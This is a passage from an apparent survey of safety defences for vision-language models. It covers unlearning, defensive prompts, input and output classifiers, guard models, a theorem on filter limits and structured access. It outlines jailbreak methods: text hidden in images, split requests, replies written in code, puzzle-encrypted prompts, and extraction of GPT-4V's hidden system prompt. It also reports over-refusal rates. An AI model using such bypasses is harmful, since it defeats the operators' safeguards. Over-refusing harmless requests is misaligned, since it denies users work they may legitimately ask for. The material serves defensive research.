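Llama Guard, an automatic judge, classified each reply as harmful or harmless. On a set of attacks that pair an altered image with harmless text, the attack success rate fell from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.9 to 2.1 per cent for LLaVA-1.6. On a broader set of image attacks, it fell from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 40.7 to 1.6 per cent for LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed. Text-only training took about 2.2 hours, compared with about 14 hours for the versions that used images.

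Chakraborty and colleagues' comparison does not support their conclusion that adding images brings no benefit. Their multimodal unlearning used only one small set of attacks, with forbidden text rendered in pictures, while the text data covered many kinds of harm. They acknowledge that this narrow coverage probably explains the difference. When they used supervised fine-tuning on a more diverse set of image attacks, the attack success rate on the altered images was 7.9 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, almost the same as for text-only unlearning. The variety of the data may matter more than whether it includes images.

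Their result still seems to conflict with VLGuard's, where text-only training barely helped LLaVA with text in pictures. The training method may explain the difference. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorise prompts and their refusals, whereas unlearning moves it away from harmful answers more generally.

In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how far the protection from training on text extends to images. They trained LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to the language model in different ways, on 1,500 harmful text examples. At first the protection carried over to images. On a standard set of 500 pictures containing forbidden text, all three models refused more than 95 per cent of the time.

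The researchers then made new pictures of the same general kind in eleven styles, and much of the behaviour returned. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, attacks succeeded 69.2 per cent of the time on LLaVA, 57.7 per cent on InstructBLIP and 64.4 per cent on IDEFICS. Llama Guard judged far fewer replies unsafe: 16.3, 19.2 and 39.4 per cent. (The paper gives the number of pictures as 90, but all these percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 104.)

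The actual rate of harmful answers probably lies between the two measures. A search for refusal phrases overcounts them because it treats nonsense as a successful attack, and unlearned models produce a lot of nonsense. Llama Guard undercounts them. Three people labelled a sample of replies without knowing which model had written them, and by their labels Llama Guard missed 49 per cent of the unsafe replies overall and 74 per cent of those from unlearned models. A developer who relies on one automatic judge could easily overestimate how well a repair works.

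One possible explanation is that the models had learned to refuse a particular style of picture. Neither study tested harmless requests in the same style, so the results would not have shown this kind of over-refusal. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the training changed what the models tend to say without erasing the underlying knowledge.

Unlearning from images carried over to text less reliably. On 72 written requests about the same topics, Llama Guard still classified 13.9 per cent of LLaVA's replies as unsafe, against 9.7 per cent for IDEFICS and 2.8 per cent for InstructBLIP. Changing only the image encoder, or only the part that connects it to the language model, had no effect on replies to text requests. Training the image encoder can still help against other attacks. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* describes training that adds random noise to pictures so that small pixel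 changes have less effect.

Balaji and colleagues also propose a remedy called CrossInf. It estimates which parts of the language model most affect behaviour across both kinds of input, then applies unlearning only to those parts. On the written requests, it cut LLaVA's unsafe replies from 13.9 to 1.4 per cent. On the new pictures, Llama Guard flagged no replies from any of the three models as unsafe in their best setting.

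That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama Guard misses so many unsafe replies from unlearned models. Even in its best setting, LLaVA failed to refuse 47.1 per cent of the pictures. The best setting differed between models, and the researchers chose it using the results on these same pictures. InstructBLIP failed to refuse 13.5 per cent when they trained the top 10 per cent of its parts, but 63.5 per cent when they trained the top 30 per cent, which is worse than it did without CrossInf. A developer would need a separate set of tests to choose the setting.

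Chen and colleagues had more success with two other forms of unlearning, which they applied to VLGuard's image-and-text data. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps only the rejected half of DPO:

L_NPO = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)))].

The loss falls as the model assigns the unsafe example x a lower probability than the original model did. Training doesn't need a refusal as the correct answer, so the model is less likely to learn to connect an opening word with refusing. The other method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal state for unsafe inputs towards a random vector.

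After the same misleading rewordings, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with NPO and 10.2 per cent with RMU, compared with 55.0 per cent for supervised fine-tuning with VLGuard mixed in. The model refused 11.7 per cent of reworded harmless questions with NPO and 7.6 per cent with RMU, compared with 91.8 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy on a standard set of picture questions fell by about one percentage point.

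With RMU, the model refused only 4.8 per cent of VLGuard's harmful requests and gave irrelevant replies to 94.0 per cent. These replies are harmless, but a user whose innocent question triggers one gets nonsense with no explanation. Chen and colleagues counted only refusals when they measured over-refusal, so they would have missed such cases. The small loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures suggests that such cases are rare there, but they may not be rare for questions about medicines or weapons.

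### Defensive prompts

A defensive prompt relies on abilities the model already has. AdaShield (Wang et al., 2024) is a well-known example for VLMs. In its static version, the operator puts a fixed text before the user's question. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes this text as an instruction to check both the picture and the question, refuse if either shows unsafe intent, and otherwise answer normally.

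The adaptive version uses a second language model to rewrite this text repeatedly against a small set of harmful examples. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), this produces a pool of prompts with rules for different kinds of attack. The system picks the most suitable prompt for each new request. If the request is not similar enough to any known attack, the system can skip the extra text, which reduces over-refusal. But a new kind of attack may also resemble nothing in the pool and so receive no protection.

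*MMJ-Bench* (2024) compared the static and adaptive versions on MM-SafetyBench, a public set of image attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, the static prompt cut the attack success rate from 27.0 to 1.5 per cent and the adaptive version to 0.6 per cent. Across six models, the average fell from 22.2 per cent to 3.5 per cent with the static prompt and 2.0 per cent with the adaptive version. On LLaVA-1.6 the static prompt did better, at 0.5 per cent against 2.9. An integrator with little time may therefore get most of the benefit from the hand-written static prompt.

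However, these attacks did not adapt to the prompt. VLGuard's fine-tuning also did very well on fixed tests until Chen and colleagues designed rewordings around its training data. AdaShield would need a similar test before anyone calls it as strong as training.

Users may also be able to read a defensive prompt. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts*, got GPT-4V to reveal its hidden instructions and turned them into an attack. The attack made the model name a person in a photograph, correctly or not, in 59 per cent of English-language tests. Operators should therefore assume that a defensive prompt will leak, and leave out anything that must stay secret.

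Wu and colleagues tested prompts as a defence on a different model, LLaVA-1.5, with 170 photographs of people. Their safety prompt forbade naming real people or guessing traits such as their religion or finances, and gave the model steps for deciding when to refuse. In some runs they also asked the model about its content policy before the real request. The table shows how often the model then gave a name. The bit counts indicate how much the researchers compressed the model's weights.

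| Model | Default prompt | Safety prompt | Default prompt, policy question first | Safety prompt, policy question first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4-bit | 57.6% | 35.3% | 18.2% | 12.9% |
| 7B, 8-bit | 76.5% | 63.5% | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| 13B, 4-bit | 44.7% | 4.1% | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| 13B, 8-bit | 67.1% | 8.2% | 32.9% | 11.8% |

The larger model followed the safety prompt much better. With 8-bit weights, the smaller one still named someone in almost two thirds of cases, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it "forgets" the prompt. Asking the smaller model about the policy first cut that rate to 1.8 per cent, but asking the larger model the same question made the safety prompt less effective. An integrator therefore has to test each addition on the model it uses.

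The results also varied by topic. With the safety prompt, the 8-bit version of the larger model stopped guessing people's finances altogether, but it still guessed their mental state in 36 per cent of cases. The smaller model guessed mental state in 97 per cent of cases.

These tests used direct questions, which LLaVA rarely refused under its default prompt. They measure whether a prompt can make a model follow a rule that it mostly didn't follow before. That is useful to an integrator, but the tests don't show whether the model would still follow the rule during a jailbreak attempt. The 59 per cent figure comes from an attack on GPT-4V, so it can't serve as the baseline for the defence.

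### Does refusal belong in the weights?

There is a good case for training some refusals into the weights. A defensive prompt protects only the product whose operator adds it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the prompt out. The privacy experiment suggests that training also extends to some harms that nobody listed. And the difference between the two sizes of LLaVA is evidence that a defensive prompt works only if the model has been trained to follow instructions well.

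Further training can weaken the refusals trained into a model's weights. Zong and colleagues found that ordinary training with images weakened Vicuna's refusals, and they cite earlier work in which even a small amount of further text training did the same to other language models. Someone who holds the weights can therefore lose the refusals by accident or remove them on purpose.

Some rules also depend on the product, so they fit better in a prompt than in the weights. Naming the people in a photograph may be welcome in a family album but unacceptable in a public chatbot. Because training the model to refuse everywhere would remove the feature from the album, the developer can train it to answer and leave the chatbot's operator to add a rule to the prompt. The operator can change that rule the same day a bypass becomes public and remove it if it gets in the way of harmless users.

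The claim is therefore most convincing for outputs that are unacceptable in every product, such as sexual images of children. Even for these, training alone is a weak guarantee, because models in both the VLGuard and text-only unlearning experiments refused almost everything on one test but failed on requests with the same meaning in another form.

Prompting a model to refuse unsafe requests and training it to refuse them can also fail together, because both rely on the model to recognize that a request is unsafe. If the model doesn't connect a photograph of bleach with a question about drinking it, neither will help. A separate classifier might still catch the request, unless it misses the same connection.

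A defensive prompt is a sensible first step for an integrator facing a public bypass without new weights, because it takes little effort to try. Before relying on it, the integrator should test the reported request in many wordings and picture styles, along with harmless requests that resemble it. If the bypass still works too often, or the model starts refusing ordinary customers' requests, rewriting the prompt again may not be enough.

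## Screening and cleaning what goes in and what comes out

An operator can also add or tighten a filter without changing the model's weights. Some related defences rewrite suspicious inputs instead of blocking them.

Filters can add a lot to refusal training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested models on a random tenth of the prompts that hired testers had written to attack a filtered version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and the ordinary safety-trained model to about 14 per cent. An input filter cut the rate to 2 per cent, and filters on both input and output cut it to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate was low, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the filters.

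### One request through a filtered service

A service with all the common checks would process the earlier example, a photograph of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?", in six steps.

1. **Text check.** A classifier reads the typed words. "Should I drink this?" contains nothing forbidden, so it passes. This check misses any meaning that is in the picture. It can also miss a written request that the user has broken into pieces and scattered through a long, harmless text, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found.
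2. **Reading text in the image.** Software extracts any words from the picture and sends them to the text check. It finds "bleach" if the label faces the camera. It may miss distorted lettering that the VLM itself can read, and it ignores everything that the picture shows without words.
3. **Captioning.** Another model describes the picture in a sentence or two. If the caption is "a white plastic bottle on a kitchen table", the danger is gone from the description but is still in the photograph.
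4. **Joint classification.** A guard model receives the picture and the question together, so it can connect bleach with drinking. It can still fail on combinations unlike those in its training data.
5. **Generation.** The model may refuse by itself. Some filters also check the reply while the model is writing it and stop it partway, but the user may already have read the beginning.
6. **Output check.** A classifier examines the finished reply or picture. It can miss an answer that the model has written in code at the user's request.

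The bleach question also shows why a service needs to check the output. The same input can produce a good answer ("No, it is poisonous") or a dangerous one ("Yes"), and a filter that blocks the question also blocks the warning. However, an output check given only the word "Yes" can't detect the danger, so it also needs the question and the picture.

Software bugs can let harmful output through even when the classifier works well. During Sharma and colleagues' tests, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a reply. One tester's report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, until the researchers traced the result to this bug.

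Adding checks helps most when they miss different harmful requests. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests independently, only 1 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same requests, the second check adds nothing. A harmless request has to pass every check, so six checks that each block 0.1 per cent of harmless requests could together block almost 0.6 per cent.

### Cleaning the input with BlueSuffix

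Cleaning an input lets the user get an answer even if the system wrongly suspected the request. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed *BlueSuffix*, a three-part cleaning system for operators who can't see inside the model they protect.

The image purifier adds random noise to the picture in small steps and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of model that generates pictures by removing noise. Each noise step computes

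x_s = √α_s · x_{s−1} + √(1 − α_s) · ε,

where x_{s−1} is the picture before the step, ε is random noise and α_s sets how much of the picture remains. The noise drowns out small changes that an attacker has made to the pixels, and the diffusion model then restores a natural-looking picture without them. Large lettering and recognisable objects should survive this process, so the purifier is mainly a defence against optimised pixels.

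The text purifier is a language model, either GPT-4o or the open-weight Llama-3-8B. It rewrites the user's text in more detail while keeping its meaning, which should make a disguised request easier for the VLM to recognise.

The last part is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which writes a short reminder that the system appends to the text. Zhao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. GPT-2 wrote a suffix, LLaVA answered the cleaned request with the suffix attached, and GPT-4o judged the answer. The reward R(y) was 1 for a harmless answer y and 0 for a harmful one. Training maximised

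E[R(y) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Here π is the suffix generator, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, D_KL measures how much their outputs differ, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Without the penalty, GPT-2 might learn to write the same odd string every time because that string happened to score well.

The table shows how often a combined attack on the image and text led to an answer that GPT-4o judged harmful. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which also supplied the topics for training the suffix generator.

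| Model | No defence | Image purifier | Safety prompt | Purifier and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.3% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 16.1% | 9.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 58.5% | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

BlueSuffix did best on every model. But on Gemini, the only commercial model tested, a safety prompt alone removed almost all of the harmful answers. An operator of a model with good safety training may therefore gain little from using BlueSuffix instead of a safety prompt.

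Against four attacks that changed only the picture or only the text, BlueSuffix cut the rate of harmful answers to zero on all the models. The rounding of the other percentages suggests 40 to 100 requests per test, so the true rates could still be several per cent. LLaVA with VLGuard's safety training gave harmful answers to 58 and 71 per cent of requests under the two text attacks, almost as many as with no defence. BlueSuffix's cleaning therefore helped against attacks that this training had not prepared the model for.

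Cleaning removes the disguise from a harmful request, but the model still has to refuse the request itself. On RedTeam2K, another public dataset, BlueSuffix cut MiniGPT-4's rate of harmful answers under the combined attack from 82.2 to 14.9 per cent. For the same requests without a disguise, it cut the rate only from 29.2 to 17.0 per cent.

The suffix's training used information from both picture and text, because LLaVA's answers depended on both. In use, however, GPT-2 reads only the rewritten text, so it can't respond to what a particular picture shows. Zhao and colleagues say that the suffix uses information from both, and they report that the mutual information between the inputs and the output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they counted the suffix as an input. But counting an extra input can never lower the true value of this measure,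 and a small rise on 50 examples is weak evidence.

The loss to harmless users looks modest. LLaVA gave satisfactory answers to 81.6 per cent of 500 harmless prompts without a defence, 78.0 per cent with BlueSuffix and 74.8 per cent with the safety prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of text tasks to which the researchers added pictures, so few answers can have depended on fine visual detail. An operator should test separately whether the purifier damages small print in a scanned contract or a faint line on an X-ray.

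An integrator should also be careful about using only part of the system. Without the suffix, the text purifier sometimes made an attack stronger, perhaps because a clearer, more detailed request is easier to answer. The complete system remained effective when Zhao and colleagues repeated the combined attack on its cleaned prompts, and LLaVA's rate rose only from 4.7 to 5.6 per cent.

### Replacing the picture with words

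ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), proposed by Gou and colleagues in 2024, removes the picture when an answer looks unsafe. The VLM first answers normally and then judges its own answer. If it classifies the answer as unsafe, it writes a description of the picture, guided by the user's question, and answers again using only the description and the question.

Replacing the picture with a written description uses the refusals that the language model learned from text. It requires no training, and most harmless requests keep their picture. Optimised pixels should also lose most of their effect, because the description does not preserve them. For the bleach photograph, a good description would put the word "bleach" next to the question about drinking, making it easier for the model to connect the two.

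The weak point is the model's judgement of its own answer. A model that tells someone to drink bleach because it did not recognise the container may also miss the mistake when it checks its answer. Removing the picture also leaves a written jailbreak in the text.

Decoy images can also weaken any defence that depends on captions. An attacker can surround the harmful content with unrelated pictures, so a short description of the whole input may omit it. A longer description could include it, but only as a few words among many harmless ones. Describing each picture separately would reduce this problem, though the system would still have to detect when several harmless-looking descriptions add up to a harmful request.

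### Guard models for pictures and text

A guard model that processes images is usually a VLM that its developer has fine-tuned to classify content instead of responding to it. The original Llama Guard, which served as the automatic judge in the unlearning experiments, processes only text. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes an image together with text and classifies either the user's request or the model's reply as safe or unsafe. In 2025, Meta released Llama Guard 4, which handles text with or without images.

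GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This could help with split requests, because the model can put the parts together step by step. Writing out the reasoning also takes more computation than giving a one-word verdict.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, tested both kinds of guard against an attack that combines text in images, split requests and unrelated material. The VLM answered only the inputs that the guard let through, and an automatic judge then classified each answer as harmful or not.

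Without a guard, Qwen3-VL-4B gave harmful answers to 48.13 per cent of 750 requests from HADES. OpenAI's moderation API, which filters both pictures and text, missed almost all of the attack inputs, so it can't have lowered that rate much. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of GuardReasoner-VL did substantially better, but the attack still succeeded often. A filter that accepts pictures may therefore still be unable to combine what several of them contain.

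The test used only harmful requests, so it gives no false positive rate. GuardReasoner-VL might catch more attacks because it interprets them more accurately, or partly because it blocks more requests overall, including harmless ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues placed the guards only on the input. Checking the replies might have stopped some attacks, since the VLM had to combine the pieces of the request to answer it.

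### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what is and isn't permitted, whereas moderation filters often need many real examples of what they should block. For chemical weapons, the rules permit topics such as common medications and school chemistry, and restrict topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each rule. Software then translates and rewords them and adds known jailbreak techniques. Another model writes new attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and on harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, the company's engineers can change the rules and generate new training data without first collecting real attacks.

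One classifier checks the user's input. After each token of the reply, another predicts how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If that likelihood passes a threshold, the service stops the reply.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the best-known results don't all come from the same one. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make the guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

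The later version covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of software-generated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, but the human testers never attacked it. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and required 23.7 per cent more computation. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader set of rules, it refused about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic.

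In May 2025 Anthropic added such classifiers to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they initially covered only biological weapons, and slower checks run afterward measured how often they failed. Filters this narrow don't block sexual images or violence. The method could in principle cover them, but someone would have to write new rules and measure the false positives again.

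Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could break a request into pieces that the input classifier did not connect, or have the model reply in a code that the output classifier could not interpret without the question. These attacks also made the answers worse, with two of them lowering Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49.0 per cent. The difference between the two suggests a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

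Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request. This was more robust but used 50 per cent more compute. To reduce the compute needed, they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

In the final design, a linear probe does the screening. It calculates

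p = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b),

where p is the estimated probability of harm, ψ_t is the guarded model's internal state at token t, W and b are learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function. The model computes ψ_t anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token would not count as evidence of harm. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

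z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The next table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
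| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small and large classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the model, down from about 24 per cent for the older design.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have uncovered 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none by luck is about 12 per cent. The researchers also changed half of the questions and the reward scheme between campaigns. Testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the design with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside it found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

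The reduction in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent, but their reconstruction of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent. These figures count all refusals, including correct ones, so they are not false positive rates. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

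None of these results measures protection against image attacks. Sharma and colleagues mention that testers tried putting text in images but report no separate result for it, and Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss images. A linear probe might work against image attacks, because the linear classifiers in the representation-shift experiments are the same kind of tool and worked on inputs with images. But those classifiers were trained on examples with images, and a probe trained only on text might fail when an image moves the model into an unfamiliar state.

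### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 was harmful, and about eleven in twelve of the filter's blocks were wrong. The share of wrong blocks rises when harmful requests are rarer. Suppose 100 of one million requests are harmful, and a better filter detects 95 per cent of them with a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent. It stops 95 harmful requests but also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 1.9 per cent of its blocks are correct.

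In general, the share of blocks that are correct is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f),

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. Better detection barely helps in this example. Even a filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would be right in only 2 per cent of its blocks. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or one harmless request in 10,500.

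Very low refusal rates do not remove the problem. At the 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a million requests would lead to 500 refusals. If 95 of these were harmful, about four in five would still be mistakes. (The real share of harmful requests on Claude could be higher or lower than in this example.)

An operator should therefore send blocked requests to a slower, more accurate check rather than suspend an account because of a single block. If that check released 90 per cent of the harmless requests and kept 95 per cent of the harmful ones blocked, about 500 wrong blocks and 90 correct ones would remain. A two-stage design does this automatically, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but does not affect the user.

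When a bypass becomes public and many people try it, more of the filter's blocks are correct. If 10,000 of the million requests are harmful, the same filter stops 9,500 of them and blocks 4,950 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its blocks are correct. This is a good reason to make a filter stricter for a short time, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5, and to loosen it once the attempts die down.

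### Can a cheap filter catch everything?

Better training data would lower these error rates, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no cheap input filter can catch every harmful prompt. Their main result rests on four assumptions:

- The operator does not trust the model, and some prompts make it produce harmful output.
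- The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developer can send the model test prompts, but the filter can't see the model's weights or internal states.
- The filter must let through nearly all prompts from a varied source of harmless ones. Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

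The assumption about speed is reasonable for most services. If a filter were as capable as the model and its operator trusted it, the operator could use it in place of the model.

Solving a standard time-lock puzzle means computing r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing a huge power of r by n, where n is the product of two secret primes p and q. Without the primes, the only known way is to start with r and square t times in a row. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent to e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1) and then compute r^e mod n, which is enormously faster in real puzzles because t is very large. For example, take p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5. Repeated squaring mod 33 gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The shortcut reduces the exponent from 32 to 12, and 2¹² mod 33 is also 4.

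In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model chooses its words partly by random draws, so the attacker generates a harmless-looking prompt using these digits as the draws. A specially built model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. Any fast filter lacks the time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one generated with real random draws.

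This shows only that such a model can exist, not that ordinary models work this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later. Anthropic's tests provide a simpler example of the same gap, in which the model could piece together a scattered request that the input classifier had missed. Even so, in those tests a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku protected the much larger Claude Opus 4 against most attacks. The theorem does not establish how many attacks will succeed or how long people will need to find them.

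Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that, like BlueSuffix, rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Their construction hides the request in the prompt the way a watermark hides a signature in text. If the watermark survives the kinds of edits the filter makes, so does the request.

For output checks, they prove that a model and a definition of harm can exist for which no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This requires harm that is hard to recognise; their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They say an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise in the output.

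Nudity in a finished picture is much closer to the easy case, because the classifier can examine the picture however the user worded the request. The theorem is therefore no excuse for the failure rates that White Circle reported for image generators. Developers should be able to lower these rates with better output checks, although some pictures will still be hard to classify where the policy is unclear.

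A developer can also avoid the theorem's assumptions by paying for a filter as capable as the model or by using a probe. Sharma and colleagues' prototype took the first approach, using versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for both the classifiers and the guarded model. A probe reads the model's internal states, which the theorem assumes the filter can't see. If the model has decoded a hidden request in order to answer it, those states probably contain some trace of the request. An integrator can't access those states and usually can't afford a second model of the same size, so it has to rely on the output check and accept that some disguised inputs will reach the model.

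## Restricting access: the forms it takes and how each can fail

An operator that can't stop every disguised request can still limit who sends requests, how often and through which function. These limits restrict things an attacker needs, such as an account, enough attempts and an open function.

| Form | Part of the attack it acts on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model from all users | The model the attacker is aiming at | Copies or similar models remain available elsewhere |
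| Switching off image input or editing, while the rest of the service runs | The way a picture gets in, or the tool that produces the forbidden one | The same function stays open in another part of the product |
| Admitting only vetted users, whom the operator has checked | The attacker's ability to get an account | An approved person misuses the function, or someone steals the account |
| Charging for use | The attacker's budget and anonymity | The attacker pays |
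| Blocking by country | The attacker's location | The attacker connects through another country |
| Limiting attempts per user | The number of tries | The attacker opens more accounts or practises on another model |
| Banning accounts after misuse | Further attempts by a known attacker | The operator misses the misuse, or the person opens a new account |

An operator has to switch off the function that the attack uses. Switching off image input stops attacks that arrive in an uploaded picture, but it would not have stopped Mindgard's prompt. To stop that prompt, the operator has to switch off image generation.

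Account bans and limits on attempts work better when it is hard to get another account. If a new account requires only an email address, someone with fifty accounts gets fifty times the limit and loses little when the operator closes one. Charging for accounts or vetting users therefore makes both measures more effective. But no limit applies to attempts on a downloaded model, which an attacker can use to optimise an image before sending it to the hosted service.

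Blocking by country usually relies on the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A user can hide it by connecting through a server abroad. Even a perfect block stops only users inside the blocked country, so someone elsewhere can still make a sexual image of a person who lives there.

### The case for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the general case for controlling access to AI systems instead of publishing them. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model through a controlled interface and prevents them from getting around the controls by altering the model or building their own version.

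Restricting access takes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are part of the software, such as refusal training or a filter, and others are procedures. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls by stopping users from retraining the model to remove its refusals or training a copy on its answers.

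Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer that shares the file can hold back some of the information, but this cannot allow only the good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

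A hosted service avoids this problem because users get the model's answers but never the file. The developer can set different rules for different uses. For GPT-3, an early language model, OpenAI generally allowed tasks such as extracting keywords, prohibited spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts. It could also monitor use, block people who broke the rules, and change the rules later. Shevlane adds that a developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, an ability operators need when a jailbreak becomes public.

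One objection to structured access is that it gives a few companies power over how everyone else uses AI, and these companies also profit from selling it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He also argues that publishing a model distributes less power than it seems to. Each person becomes free to use the model but gets no say over how others use it, and people who already have power may gain most, since employees, for example, can't use surveillance software on their boss.

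Structured access gives a developer the means to prevent misuse, but the developer may not want to use them, and outside rules are only as effective as the institutions that make and enforce them. Hosting also requires money and staff that small laboratories may lack, so Shevlane suggests a shared platform that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets access to what.

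### The staged release of GPT-4V

OpenAI took this approach when it first released a VLM to the public. It finished training GPT-4V in 2022 but first gave outside users access in March 2023, according to its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). One early partner, Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind people and people with low vision, tested a photo-description service with nearly 200 users until early August. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

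More than a thousand other testers used the model over three months. OpenAI examined samples of their requests from July and August to learn how they used it to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. OpenAI announced the public rollout on 25 September and opened the model to outside developers on 6 November, according to Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*.

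The delay gave OpenAI time to find faults while relatively few people were exposed to them. One Be My Eyes tester reported that the model had confidently described a menu item that did not exist. OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards before launch. To test them, it turned a set of forbidden written requests into screenshots, and the launch system refused them all, which was the target.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people in photographs, and it refused more than 98 per cent of the time in internal tests. This disadvantaged blind users, many of whom wanted to know what the people they met looked like, or how they themselves looked in a picture. OpenAI said it was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone, which would give the app's users a function that the company restricted for others.

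Early partners help find ordinary errors, but they have little reason to attack the model. OpenAI therefore also asked outside experts to look for weaknesses. Even so, the attack by Wu and colleagues made GPT-4V name people in more than half of their English-language tests, so a high refusal rate before launch poorly predicted how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

### Different access for different users

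Some developers now offer a public model with strong safeguards and a less restricted version for approved users. This makes sense in cybersecurity, where someone looking for a flaw to repair may make the same request as someone looking for one to exploit, and a filter that reads only the request can't tell them apart. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

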